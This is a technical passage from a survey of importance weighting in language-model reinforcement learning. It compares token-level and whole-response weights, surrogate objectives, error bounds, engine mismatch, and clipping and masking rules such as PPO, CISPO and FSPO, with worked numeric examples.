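Few off-policy evaluations of language models have been published so far, and most avoid multiplying token ratios over long free text. The clearest example with real users is *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025). At each turn, the coaching system chooses a tool and a style. The evaluation treats this pair as the action and uses a joint importance ratio for it. If the same language model then writes the text under both policies, the token ratios all equal 1 and can be left out.

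That study had to estimate the denominators, which are the probabilities with which the deployed system made each choice, and it did so with calibrated classifiers. It used self-normalised weights for the objective part of the reward and a doubly robust form for user satisfaction, and it capped every ratio at 50. The cap affected at most 0.29% of the ratios, which suggests that two choices per turn do not produce the very large weights that a thousand tokens do. The study treated each turn as a separate bandit, so its estimate omits any effect of one turn's choice on later turns, and it does not claim to give an unbiased value for whole conversations.

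*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* merges outcomes further by weighting the generated sentence rather than the prompt that the policy chose, and by sharing information between similar sentences. This is an example of the coarser text description discussed above, and it assumes that similar sentences earn similar rewards. The paper aims to learn a better prompt policy, however, so it is only indirect evidence about evaluation.

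*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) uses people's rankings of one language model's responses to estimate, without a new human study, how well another model would perform. It treats this as offline evaluation of ranked lists and proposes estimators with and without a reward model. It relies on the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the next item from those remaining, with probability proportional to its score. The data are lists of whole responses, and individual tokens have no rewards.

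*OTROPE* (2026) proposes an estimator that uses no likelihoods, though it acknowledges that importance weights can in principle correct for the difference between the two models. The estimator is based on optimal transport, which compares two distributions by finding the way to move one onto the other with the least total distance. This requires a distance between responses instead of their probabilities, so the estimator can be used on logs that never stored $\mu$'s token probabilities, where no importance weight of any kind is available. However, the result depends on whether responses that are close by that distance get similar ratings.

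## Token-level weights in training: what they correct and what they leave

Training on old responses has the same variance problem as evaluating with them, because the exact gradient contains the whole-response weight. Write $s_t$ for the prompt and the text before position $t$, and leave out the average over prompts. Differentiating the importance-sampling identity gives

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}w(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

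Most training methods for language models multiply each token's term by that token's own ratio instead:

$$g_{\text{tok}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gain in stability is large, because a single ratio does not accumulate variance over the length of the response.

To see what the token-level gradient gives up, split the whole-response weight at position $t$:

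$$w(y)=w_{1:t-1}\times\rho_t\times w_{t+1:T}.$$

The prefix weight $w_{1:t-1}$ corrects for how often each model writes the text so far. The token ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for how often each model picks this token next. The remaining product $w_{t+1:T}$ corrects for how each model finishes the response. If we average $w_{t+1:T}R$ over $\mu$'s continuations, we get $Q^\pi(s_t,y_t)$, the expected reward when $\pi$ writes the rest. If we average $R$ alone, we get $Q^\mu(s_t,y_t)$, the expected reward when $\mu$ writes the rest. *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* lists the same three differences as the action, state and value mismatches:

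| Mismatch | What differs between μ and π | Factor that corrects it | Present in the token-level gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The choice of the next token | $\rho_t$ | Yes |
| State | The prefixes that the model writes | $w_{1:t-1}$ | No |
| Continuation value | The expected reward from here on | $w_{t+1:T}$ | No |

If the whole response is one action, the action mismatch is the only mismatch, because neither the prompts nor the reward for a finished response depends on the policy.

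### The surrogate objective

The token-level gradient is the exact gradient of a different quantity, the surrogate objective. Kakade and Langford introduced it in 2002, and two widely used training methods later adopted it: trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, write it for language models as

$$L_\mu(\pi)=J(\mu)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[A^\mu(s_t,a)\big].$$

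The model $\mu$ generates the text before position $t$, $\pi$ samples the token at $t$, and $\mu$ generates the rest of the response. The advantage $A^\mu$ measures how much that token adds to the expected reward. The surrogate sums these gains over all positions, each computed as if $\pi$ had sampled only that token.

The proof that $\nabla L_\mu=g_{\text{tok}}$ takes three steps. The prefixes and $A^\mu$ depend only on $\mu$, so they stay fixed when the parameters of $\pi$ change. For each prefix, the derivative of $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)Q^\mu(s,a)$ is then the average of $\rho_t\,Q^\mu(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ under $\mu$. The value $V^\mu(s)$ drops out because the probabilities sum to one. The logged reward $R$ can replace $Q^\mu$ because $Q^\mu$ is the average of $R$ given the text up to and including token $t$.

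Both weightings are thus unbiased, but for different objectives, as Han and Hu emphasise. When people call token-level weighting biased, they mean biased as an estimate of $\nabla J$. Han and Hu also show that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average of $g_{\text{tok}}$ unchanged, because $\rho_t\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero after every prefix. Training on old data without ratios loses this property.

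How far is $L_\mu$ from $J$? Kakade and Langford's performance difference identity gives

$$J(\pi)=J(\mu)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[A^\mu(s_t,a)\big].$$

The only change is that the prefixes now come from $\pi$. The formula for $\pi$'s reward is exact even though it uses $\mu$'s advantages, because each term counts the gain from one departure from $\mu$ and the later terms count the later departures. The continuation mismatch appears when we differentiate, because making an early token more likely also changes which prefixes occur later, and the surrogate holds those prefixes fixed.

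With an outcome reward, the surrogate simplifies to

$$L_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big)R(y)\Big].$$

This is the average reward under the first-order weight from the previous section. In the two-token example it equals 0.55, while the true average reward is 0.64.

### Both gradients in the two-token example

Let $p$ be the probability that $\pi$ writes "a" first, and $q$ the probability that it writes "a" again after a first "a". Only "aa" earns a reward, so $J=pq$. Here $p=q=0.8$, and the corresponding probabilities under $\mu$ are both 0.5.

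| Derivative with respect to | Exact | Token-level |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, the first "a" | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| $q$, the second "a" after a first "a" | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The two errors have different causes. The value of a first "a" is the probability that a second "a" follows. That probability is 0.8 under $\pi$, but the surrogate uses $\mu$ to finish the response, which lowers it to 0.5. This incorrect continuation value causes the error in the derivative with respect to $p$.

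No text follows the second token, so its continuation value is correct (1 for "a" and 0 for "b"). But the choice matters only if the first token was "a", which happens in 80% of $\pi$'s responses and 50% of $\mu$'s. This state mismatch makes the derivative with respect to $q$ wrong.

Working out the surrogate for other values of $p$ and $q$ gives

$$L_\mu=0.5p+0.5q-0.25.$$

This is the tangent plane to $pq$ at $\mu$'s probabilities, $(0.5,0.5)$. Han and Hu state the general result that the surrogate is a linear approximation, at $\mu$, of the average reward in the space of policies. Its slope with respect to the token probabilities is therefore constant, so the token-level gradient still uses the average reward's slope at $\mu$ however far $\pi$ has moved.

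In this example the token-level gradient is too small but has the right direction. With different rewards, one of its components can have the wrong sign. Suppose that any response beginning with "b" earns 0.6, while "aa" still earns 1 and "ab" earns 0. If $\pi$ finishes the response, a first "a" has an expected reward of 0.8, so the exact derivative with respect to $p$ is $0.8-0.6=+0.2$. If $\mu$ finishes it, the expected reward is only 0.5, so the token-level derivative is $0.5-0.6=-0.1$. Following the token-level gradient therefore makes a first "a" less likely when training should make it more likely.

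Maximising this surrogate without limit would lead to $p=0$ and $q=1$. The surrogate there is 0.85, but the true average reward is 0.6, barely above $\mu$'s 0.55. Always writing "aa" would earn a reward of 1. Small steps with fresh samples can avoid this outcome because the derivative with respect to $q$ is positive from the start, which makes a second "a" more likely. Once the sampling model follows "a" with "a" more than 60% of the time, the derivative with respect to $p$ also becomes positive.

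### Replacing the product by a sum

Zheng and colleagues arrive at the token-level gradient by approximating the whole-response weight. With each token ratio written as $\rho_t=1+\delta_t$, they replace the product by the first-order weight:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

Since $\mu$ does not depend on the parameters, and $\nabla\delta_t=\nabla\rho_t=\rho_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$,

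$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,\nabla w]\approx\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_t\nabla\rho_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_t\rho_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]=g_{\text{tok}}.$$

Zheng and colleagues write their token-level objective as $\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\sum_t\rho_t]$, a plain sum of ratios. This sum exceeds the first-order weight by $T-1$, which does not depend on $\pi$, so the two give the same gradient but very different values. When $\pi=\mu$, every ratio is 1, so the whole-response weight is 1 but the sum of ratios is $T$. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the objective is then 1,000 times the average reward. In the two-token example, the objective is 0.80, while the true average reward is 0.64.

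A trainer can therefore use the sum of ratios to compute updates, but not to estimate how well $\pi$ performs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by stating their results for $\sum_t(\rho_t-1)$. They note that using $\mu$'s average reward as the baseline has the same effect.

In *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the sum of token ratios as an approximation to the average reward itself, then prove a theorem that assumes token-level weighting is unbiased. They study why training on samples drawn at a high temperature, which flattens the next-token distribution, keeps a model's outputs varied. In one experiment, they sample at the ordinary temperature and use token ratios to imitate the high one. Outputs stayed varied,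 and they conclude that the distribution matters more than the particular samples. But the ratios only change how much each next token counts, and the prefixes still come from sampling at the ordinary temperature. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about token choices after ordinary-temperature text than about whole responses sampled at high temperature.

Even near $\mu$, the surrogate approximates the gradient of $J$ less accurately than its value. The terms it drops are products of two or more deviations, so the error in $J$ is second-order. Differentiating removes one factor and leaves a first-order error in the gradient. If $p=q=0.51$ in the original example, the surrogate is 0.2600 and the true average reward is 0.2601. The surrogate's derivative is 0.50 and the true derivative is 0.51, an error of about 2%.

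### Where the approximation fails

It is not enough for each ratio to be close to 1. Suppose $\mu$ gives two tokens equal probability at every position, and $\pi$ changes the probabilities to 0.525 and 0.475. The ratios are then 1.05 and 0.95, and a typical response has about the same number of each. The table also includes a response in which the ratios all deviate slightly from 1 in the same direction.

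| Token ratios in the response | First-order weight | Whole-response weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1.05 and 5 of 0.95 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50 of 1.05 and 50 of 0.95 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 500 of 1.05 and 500 of 0.95 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 of 1.001 | 2 | 2.72 |

The reason is that $\log(1+\delta)\approx\delta-\delta^2/2$ for small $\delta$, so

$$w\approx\exp\Big(\sum_t\delta_t-\tfrac12\sum_t\delta_t^2\Big).$$

Positive and negative deviations can cancel in $\sum_t\delta_t$, but their squares always add up in $\sum_t\delta_t^2$. With 1,000 deviations of size 0.05, half the sum of squares is 1.25, and $e^{-1.25}\approx0.29$. The approximation needs both sums to be small compared with 1, which is harder to satisfy for longer responses.

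In the 1,000-token response where half the tokens have a ratio of 1.05 and half have 0.95, the exact gradient multiplies every token's term by 0.29. The token-level gradient multiplies each term by that token's own ratio, so the response counts about 3.5 times as much as it should. Rare responses with very large whole-response weights count far too little.

A trainer that records $\mu$'s token probabilities can calculate both the token-level and whole-response weights for every response with almost no extra computation. If the two differ widely on typical responses, the first-order argument does not justify the update. Agreement is some evidence that the argument applies, but not proof, because the sample may miss the responses with the largest weights.

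### How large the error can be

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the difference between the true average reward and the surrogate exactly. After moving the minus sign inside, their formula is

$$J(\pi)-L_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big(\prod_{j>t}\rho_j-1\Big)\Big].$$

Each term multiplies the deviation at one token by the combined deviation of all later tokens. In the two-token example, only "aa" contributes, so the difference, $0.64-0.55$, is $0.25\times0.6\times0.6=0.09$.

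The error therefore comes from pairs and larger groups of tokens. If the reward were a sum of contributions from each token, and neither model's token probabilities depended on the previous text, the error terms would average to zero and the surrogate would be exact for responses of any length. The error can be large when the reward depends on combinations of tokens, as when one wrong step makes a maths solution incorrect.

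A response has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tokens, which suggests why the classical bound grows with the square of the length. The total variation distance between two next-token distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest such distance between $\pi$ and $\mu$ after any prefix. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$|J(\pi)-L_\mu(\pi)|\le 2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

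The proof samples a response from each model, with the random draws matched so that the models pick the same token as often as possible. The responses first differ at any given position with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so their prefixes differ by position $t$ with probability at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. Choosing the next token from $\pi$ instead of $\mu$ changes the expected reward by at most $2\varepsilon$. The average of this change over one model's prefixes differs from its average over the other's by at most twice the product of these two bounds, or $4(t-1)\varepsilon^2$. Summing over the positions gives the bound on the error. In the two-token example, $\varepsilon=0.3$ and the bound is 0.36, four times the actual error.

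Li, Liu and colleagues shrink the part of the bound that comes from differing prefixes. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $\kappa$ is here the largest value of $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ for the next token after any prefix. Pinsker's inequality, $\varepsilon\le\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, turns the classical bound into $T(T-1)\kappa$.

Their $T^{3/2}$ bound relies on the fact that Kullback–Leibler divergences add up along a text. By position $t$, the divergence between the two prefix distributions is at most $(t-1)\kappa$, so their total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\kappa/2}$. This grows with the square root of the position, while the matching argument gave growth in proportion to the position. The result is

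$$|J(\pi)-L_\mu(\pi)|\le\tfrac43\,T^{3/2}\kappa,\qquad\text{if }\kappa\le 2/T.$$

Their linear bound also uses $K$, the divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses. No prefix distribution can differ by more than the whole responses do, which gives

$$|J(\pi)-L_\mu(\pi)|\le 2T\sqrt{\kappa K}.$$

Li, Liu and colleagues evaluate the bounds for 4,096 tokens with $\kappa=10^{-4}$ and $K=0.01$. Applying the same formulas to 100 tokens gives a comparison:

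| Bound | 100 tokens | 4,096 tokens | Needed for a bound below 1 at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T(T-1)\kappa$ | 0.99 | 1,677 | $\kappa$ below $6\times10^{-8}$ |
| $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\kappa$ | 0.13 | 35 | $\kappa$ below $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| $2T\sqrt{\kappa K}$ | 0.20 | 8.2 | $\kappa K$ below $1.5\times10^{-8}$ |

The linear bound grows linearly with response length only if $K$ stays fixed. If every position has a divergence of $\kappa$, then $K=T\kappa$ and the bound becomes $2T^{3/2}\kappa$, which is worse than the $T^{3/2}$ bound. That is why the linear bound is the larger of the two at 100 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, $K=0.01$ means the average position has about one fortieth of the largest divergence. The linear bound helps when a few positions account for most of the difference between the models.

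The reward in these calculations never exceeds 1, so none of the values at 4,096 tokens is informative. A version that uses total variation throughout gives 4.1, which is still above 1. Li, Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as the first to give non-vacuous guarantees for long responses. In the ICML abstract of *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, they claim only that it "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds", which fits these numbers better.

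A bound below 1 is also a lenient standard. To guarantee that an update improves the model, the bound must be smaller than the gain the surrogate predicts. If that gain is 0.01, $\kappa$ must be another hundred times smaller for the first two bounds in the table to give this guarantee.

The *adaptive* bound of Li, Liu and colleagues suits real text better, because at most positions in a fluent response the next token is nearly certain under both models. Let $\bar D_t$ be the average total variation distance at position $t$ over $\mu$'s own prefixes. Then

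$$|J(\pi)-L_\mu(\pi)|\le 4\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar D_t\,\min\Big(1,\ (T-t)\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{(T-t)\kappa/2}\Big).$$

If the average distances over 4,096 tokens add up to 0.1 and are spread evenly, and $\kappa=10^{-5}$, the bound is about 0.04, small enough to certify a predicted gain of 0.05. But the bound depends on $\kappa$, the maximum over every possible prefix, which no sample of responses can establish. Li, Liu and colleagues show that an average cannot replace this maximum, because two models can differ greatly after one very rare prefix and still have an average divergence close to zero.

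Qi and colleagues give a bound that contains no maximum. If rewards lie between $-\xi$ and $\xi$ and $\bar D$ is the sum of the average distances, the true improvement is at least the predicted gain minus $4\xi\bar D$. This bound can limit how much worse an update makes the model, but it can never guarantee an improvement. The predicted gain is the average of $R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)$, and $|\rho_t-1|$ averages to twice the total variation distance, so the gain is at most $2\xi\bar D$ and the bound is never above zero. In the two-token example, the bound is $0.30-2.4=-2.1$, although the true improvement is 0.39.

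All these results describe the worst case. A bound of 35 is too loose to guarantee that the surrogate is accurate at that length, but the actual error may still be small, and judging it requires other evidence.

### Stale samples and mismatched engines

Defenders of token-level weighting argue that the surrogate only has to be accurate near $\mu$. If there is no engine mismatch, the first update on a new batch starts from $\pi=\mu$, where the token-level gradient equals the exact one. Later updates on the same batch introduce some error, but the trainer can keep it small by limiting how far the policy moves before sampling a new batch, for example with PPO's clipping. *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs*, whose author first favoured the whole-response view and later changed position for this reason, describes token-level objectives as local surrogates that get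 gradually worse as $\pi$ drifts from $\mu$.

Li and Liu (2025), in a series of posts about training collapse, accept this defence for policy staleness but reject it for engine mismatch. They estimate that the bias of token-level weighting is on the order of $T^2$ times the largest per-token difference between the models. A trainer can control that difference when it comes only from the trainer's own updates. But when the inference and training programs compute different probabilities from the same weights, $\pi$ and $\mu$ differ before the first update, and sampling a new batch does not remove the difference. Li and Liu call the resulting bias "intolerable" when the mismatch is large and has several sources.

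If engine mismatch alone keeps $\kappa$ at $10^{-4}$, the $T^{3/2}$ bound exceeds 1 for responses longer than about 380 tokens, however small the updates are.

Han and Hu identify a further problem, which would remain even if the surrogate were accurate. The improvement guarantee compares the updated model with $\mu$, the inference program's version of the old model, not with the training program's version. Suppose the old model has an average reward of 0.53 in the training program and 0.50 in the inference program. An update that gives the model an average reward of 0.51 in the training program satisfies the guarantee, even though the model in that program has become worse. Han and Hu therefore recommend reducing the mismatch between the two programs.

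Li and Liu's conclusion is stronger than their bound supports, because an upper limit on the bias does not show that the bias is large. The exact remainder depends on how the deviations correlate with the reward. Updates systematically make rewarded tokens more likely, so the deviations they cause tend to correlate with it. There is no obvious reason for rounding differences to favour good tokens over bad ones, and many of their effects may cancel. That argument is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, where a switch to another sub-network can greatly change a token's probability.

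Trainers may also have some control over engine mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends on the model's current parameters, and that smaller updates can suppress it. In the measurements by Li, Zhou and Lan described in the background section, by contrast, the engine factor stayed roughly constant while staleness grew. Both results may be right, since they come from different training set-ups, but trainers should measure the mismatch throughout a run.

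Zheng and colleagues study *Routing Replay*, a direct remedy for mixture-of-experts models. During the update, the training program reuses a recorded choice of sub-networks for each token. In one version, the recorded choice comes from the training program at the old parameters, which reduces the effect of staleness. In another, it comes from the inference program, which also reduces engine mismatch.

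Both versions bring the token ratios closer to 1 and make the first-order approximation more accurate. They also change the target policy, because the trainer optimises a model with prescribed sub-networks, whereas the deployed model selects its own. Replaying the training program's choices leaves the target unchanged for the first update on each batch, but replaying the inference program's choices can alter it from the first update. Theory does not show whether the more accurate approximation is worth this extra bias, so Zheng and colleagues test this with training runs.

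The defence of token-level weighting does not cover training on old chat logs. Their token ratios can be far from 1 before training begins, and the logs are not updated as the policy improves. If training starts from $\mu$ itself, the first small steps are well founded. After that, the trainer keeps following the gradient at $\mu$, with no new samples from which to detect that the gradient has changed.

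## Clipping, truncating and dropping large weights

Trainers rarely use raw importance weights, because a single very large one can dominate an update. They replace the weight $w$ with a function $f(w)$ that limits it. Han and Hu write the common choices as

$$\min(w,C)\ \ \text{(truncation)},\qquad w\,\mathbf{1}[l\le w\le u]\ \ \text{(masking)},\qquad \mathrm{clip}(w,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\ \ \text{(clipping)}.$$

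Truncation lowers any weight above the cap $C$ to $C$. Masking sets a weight to zero if it falls outside the interval $[l, u]$, which drops the token or response. Clipping moves a weight outside its interval to the nearer endpoint, so it also raises very small weights. All three rules leave a weight of 1 unchanged and can apply to either token ratios or whole-response weights.

### The bias of a cap

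Ionides described truncated importance sampling in 2008. Its bias follows from writing $\min(w,C)$ as $w-\max(w-C,0)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(w,C)\,R]=J(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\max(w-C,0)\,R].$$

A response with a weight $w$ above $C$, meaning that the target policy $\pi$ produces it more than $C$ times as often as the logging policy $\mu$, keeps only the fraction $C/w$ of its influence. If rewards are never negative, the estimate is too low on average and leaves out part of any improvement that came from making well-rated responses more likely.

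In exchange, truncation stops the variance from growing exponentially with response length. Since $\min(w,C)^2\le Cw$, the variance per response is at most $C\,J(\pi)$ at any length when rewards are between 0 and 1. Li and Liu therefore prefer a truncated whole-response weight to the exact weight.

In the two-token example, only "aa" earns a reward, and its weight is 2.56:

| Rule | Weight on "aa" | Mean (true value 0.64) | Variance per response | Typical error with 10 responses | Typical error with 1,000 responses |
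|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 2.56 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Truncation at 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Masking above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The exact weight has the smaller typical error with 25 or more responses. Masking gives an estimate of 0 because it drops the only rewarded response. The variance of that estimate is also 0, so a developer who checked only the variance would miss the error.

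The bias can be much larger for long responses. In the earlier example of 1,000 two-way choices, $\pi$ raises one option from 50% to 55%. If every response earns a reward of 1, a cap of 2 lowers the average estimate from 1 to about 0.16. A developer can reduce the bias by raising the cap $C$ as the log grows. The variance is at most $C\,J(\pi)/n$, where $n$ is the number of responses. If $C$ increases without limit but more slowly than $n$, the bias and variance both shrink to zero.

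In training, the gradient also depends on where the cap enters the calculation. If the program treats the capped weight as a fixed number that multiplies $R\,\nabla\log\pi$, "aa" still contributes to the gradient, and the slope in the two-token example is 1.25, compared with the true 1.6. If the program instead differentiates $\min(w,C)R$, "aa" contributes nothing because the derivative of the constant $C$ is zero, and the slope is 0.

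### Rules for single tokens

PPO, the most widely copied of these methods, differentiates through the limit. For a token with estimated advantage $A_t$, its objective is

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ often set to 0.2. For a positive advantage, this equals $A_t\min(\rho_t,1+\epsilon)$, so the gradient disappears once the ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$. For a negative advantage, it equals $A_t\max(\rho_t,1-\epsilon)$, and the gradient disappears below $1-\epsilon$. In all other cases the token's gradient keeps its full ratio. PPO therefore stops pushing a token that has already moved far enough in the desired direction, but it can still bring back a token that has moved the wrong way.

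In the two-token example, with a baseline of 0.25, the average reward under $\mu$, "aa" has an advantage of 0.75 and the other responses have −0.25. While $\pi$'s probability of "a" is between 0.5 and 0.6, every ratio is in range and the slope of PPO's objective is 1.0, the same as for the surrogate objective. Above 0.6, the tokens of "aa" and every "b" lose their gradient. Only the "a" in "ab" and "ba" still has one, and its advantage is negative, so the slope becomes −0.25. PPO's objective therefore peaks at 0.6, and the policy stays near that value until the trainer samples a new batch.

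This is useful when the trainer's own updates move the ratios, but less so when the inference and training programs disagree. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that switching sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model can give a token a very large ratio. If that token has a negative advantage, PPO puts no upper limit on its gradient. Some programs therefore add *dual clipping*. For example, the training library verl drops a negative-advantage token if its ratio is above 3 (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*).

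CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced in 2025, uses the limited ratio as a fixed multiplier:

$$\mathrm{sg}\big[\min(\rho_t,C)\big]\,A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The stop-gradient symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the program does not differentiate the expression in brackets. Every token keeps a gradient. In the two-token example, with a cap of 1.2 and the same baseline, the slope at $\pi$'s current probability of 0.8 is 0.875, compared with −0.25 for PPO. The cap limits the size of each token's contribution but does not stop the policy from moving further from $\mu$.

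*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed truncated importance sampling for mismatch between the inference and training engines, including cases where the inference engine runs at reduced precision. Marek and Ryabinin set aside the other parts of each training recipe and treat this method and CISPO as the same token-level rule, with a cap of 2.

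IcePop, from the Ling Team (2025), masks tokens instead. It drops a token if the ratio between the training and inference programs is below 0.5 or above 5, and it handles policy staleness separately with PPO clipping. The table gives the number that multiplies $A_t\nabla\log\pi$ under each rule, without dual clipping:

| Token ratio | PPO, positive advantage | PPO, negative advantage | Cap at 2 | IcePop's mask |
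|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

None of these rules restores the prefix and continuation factors that token-level weighting leaves out.

### Dropping whole responses

In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed masking by the whole-response weight after four training runs with tool use collapsed. They suspected engine mismatch rather than staleness because some of those runs used only one update per batch. They also proposed a version that uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. They report that verl added the method in October 2025 and that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the geometric version.

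Whether to drop a response depends on why its weight is extreme, which can't be determined from the weight alone. If a numerical fault caused the extreme weight, the response may carry little usable information. If training made a good response much more likely, as with "aa", the mask removes the evidence of that improvement.

Some rules depend on the sign of the advantage. The documentation of Swift, a library for fine-tuning language models, describes a mask that drops a response only if it exceeds a set threshold and its advantage is negative. TOPR, another method in Marek and Ryabinin's comparison, caps the whole-response weight at 1 for negative advantages and uses a weight of exactly 1 for positive ones. These rules treat negative advantages differently because a log-probability has a maximum of zero but no minimum, so repeatedly training against an old response can push its probability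 down indefinitely.

*Trust Region Masking* drops a whole response if the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ between the two next-token distributions exceeds a threshold $\delta$ at any position. Accepted responses keep their ordinary token ratios. The trainer divides by the full batch size, so a batch with many dropped responses produces a smaller step.

Li, Liu and colleagues object to masking only the offending token because this does not reduce the largest divergence after any prefix, on which their error bounds depend. But dropping the whole response does not reduce it either. In the first version of their paper (December 2025), they claim that improvement is guaranteed if the masked surrogate is large enough. This does not follow, because $\pi$ could have become much worse after the prefixes that the mask removes. The guarantee would require $\delta$ to hold after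 every prefix, including those in dropped responses.

The exact test also requires $\mu$'s full next-token distribution at every position. Marek and Ryabinin calculate that this takes about 608 kilobytes per token for a vocabulary of 152,000, or 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. A test that uses $|\log\rho_t|$ for the sampled token takes less space, but a single token only roughly indicates how far the distributions diverge.

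### Why the same threshold treats short and long responses differently

A longer response is more likely to fail a test that every token must pass. If 1 token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, Trust Region Masking drops about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. Li, Liu and colleagues call their threshold length-invariant because $\delta$ is the same for all lengths, but it still drops a larger share of long responses.

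Whole-response weights have a similar problem. The log of the weight is a sum of log token ratios, so its standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the length $L$ if the ratios are only weakly dependent. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured a standard deviation of about $0.0304\sqrt{L}$ on 217,454 responses from a training run. The distribution was close to normal within two standard deviations, with slightly heavier tails.

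For a fixed band from $-\xi$ to $\xi$ on $\log w$, centred on the average log weight, the normal approximation gives the share of responses outside it:

$$\Pr(|\log w|>\xi)\approx 2\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\xi}{0.0304\sqrt{L}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The upper limit on $w$ for the fixed rule that Mao and colleagues tested was 1.667. They compared it with GSPO, a method from the next section that limits the geometric mean of the token ratios, often to 1.0004. Their own method, FSPO, widens the band on $\log w$ to $\pm c\sqrt{L}$. The table applies their formulas with symmetric bands and $c=0.03$:

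| Tokens | Outside a fixed band at 1.667 | Outside a geometric-mean band at 1.0004 | Outside FSPO's band | FSPO's upper limit on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 90% | 32% | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 68% | 32% | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 87% | 19% | 32% | 20 |

The fixed band gives short responses more influence than their share of the data. A fixed band on the geometric mean gives long responses more influence than their share, because averaging makes the statistic less variable as responses get longer. The percentages count both sides of the band, but a PPO-style minimum removes the gradient on only one side for each sign of the advantage, so the actual percentages are lower. Mao and colleagues still observed the same patterns in training.

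They also measured the relative variation in acceptance rates across lengths as half the average absolute deviation from the mean rate. For responses of at least 1,000 tokens, this variation was 0.162 with the fixed band, 0.264 with GSPO and 0.037 with FSPO.

FSPO centres its band on a log weight of zero because the average log weight in these runs was small compared with its spread. This is hard to reconcile with a normal distribution for very long responses. Importance weights must average to 1, so a normal log weight with a standard deviation of $0.0304\sqrt{L}$ would need a mean of $-0.0304^2L/2$, which is about −0.5 for 1,000 tokens and −4.6 for 10,000. The mean at a given length can differ somewhat from these values, since the weights need to average to 1 only across all lengths together, but it is worth measuring the average log weight when using FSPO on old data. Mao and colleagues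 keep a term for this average in their formula and say that other settings may need it.

FSPO evens out influence only between responses of different lengths. Among responses of the same length, it still clips the most extreme weights. Mao and colleagues prove that FSPO's update points in roughly the right direction, but they assume that clipping causes little distortion within each length. In the two-token example, every response has the same length, so FSPO's correction has no effect.

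### Adding a constant to the reward

Limiting the weights also generally makes the average gradient depend on any constant added to every reward. Such a constant does not change which responses are better, so it should not change the average gradient. With exact weights it has no effect, because the weighted *score* (the score is the gradient of the log-probability) averages to zero, which is also why a baseline drops out. If $f(w)$ replaces $w$, the average weighted score $m=\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(w)\nabla\log\pi]$ is generally not zero, and adding $c$ to every reward adds $c\,m$ to the average gradient.

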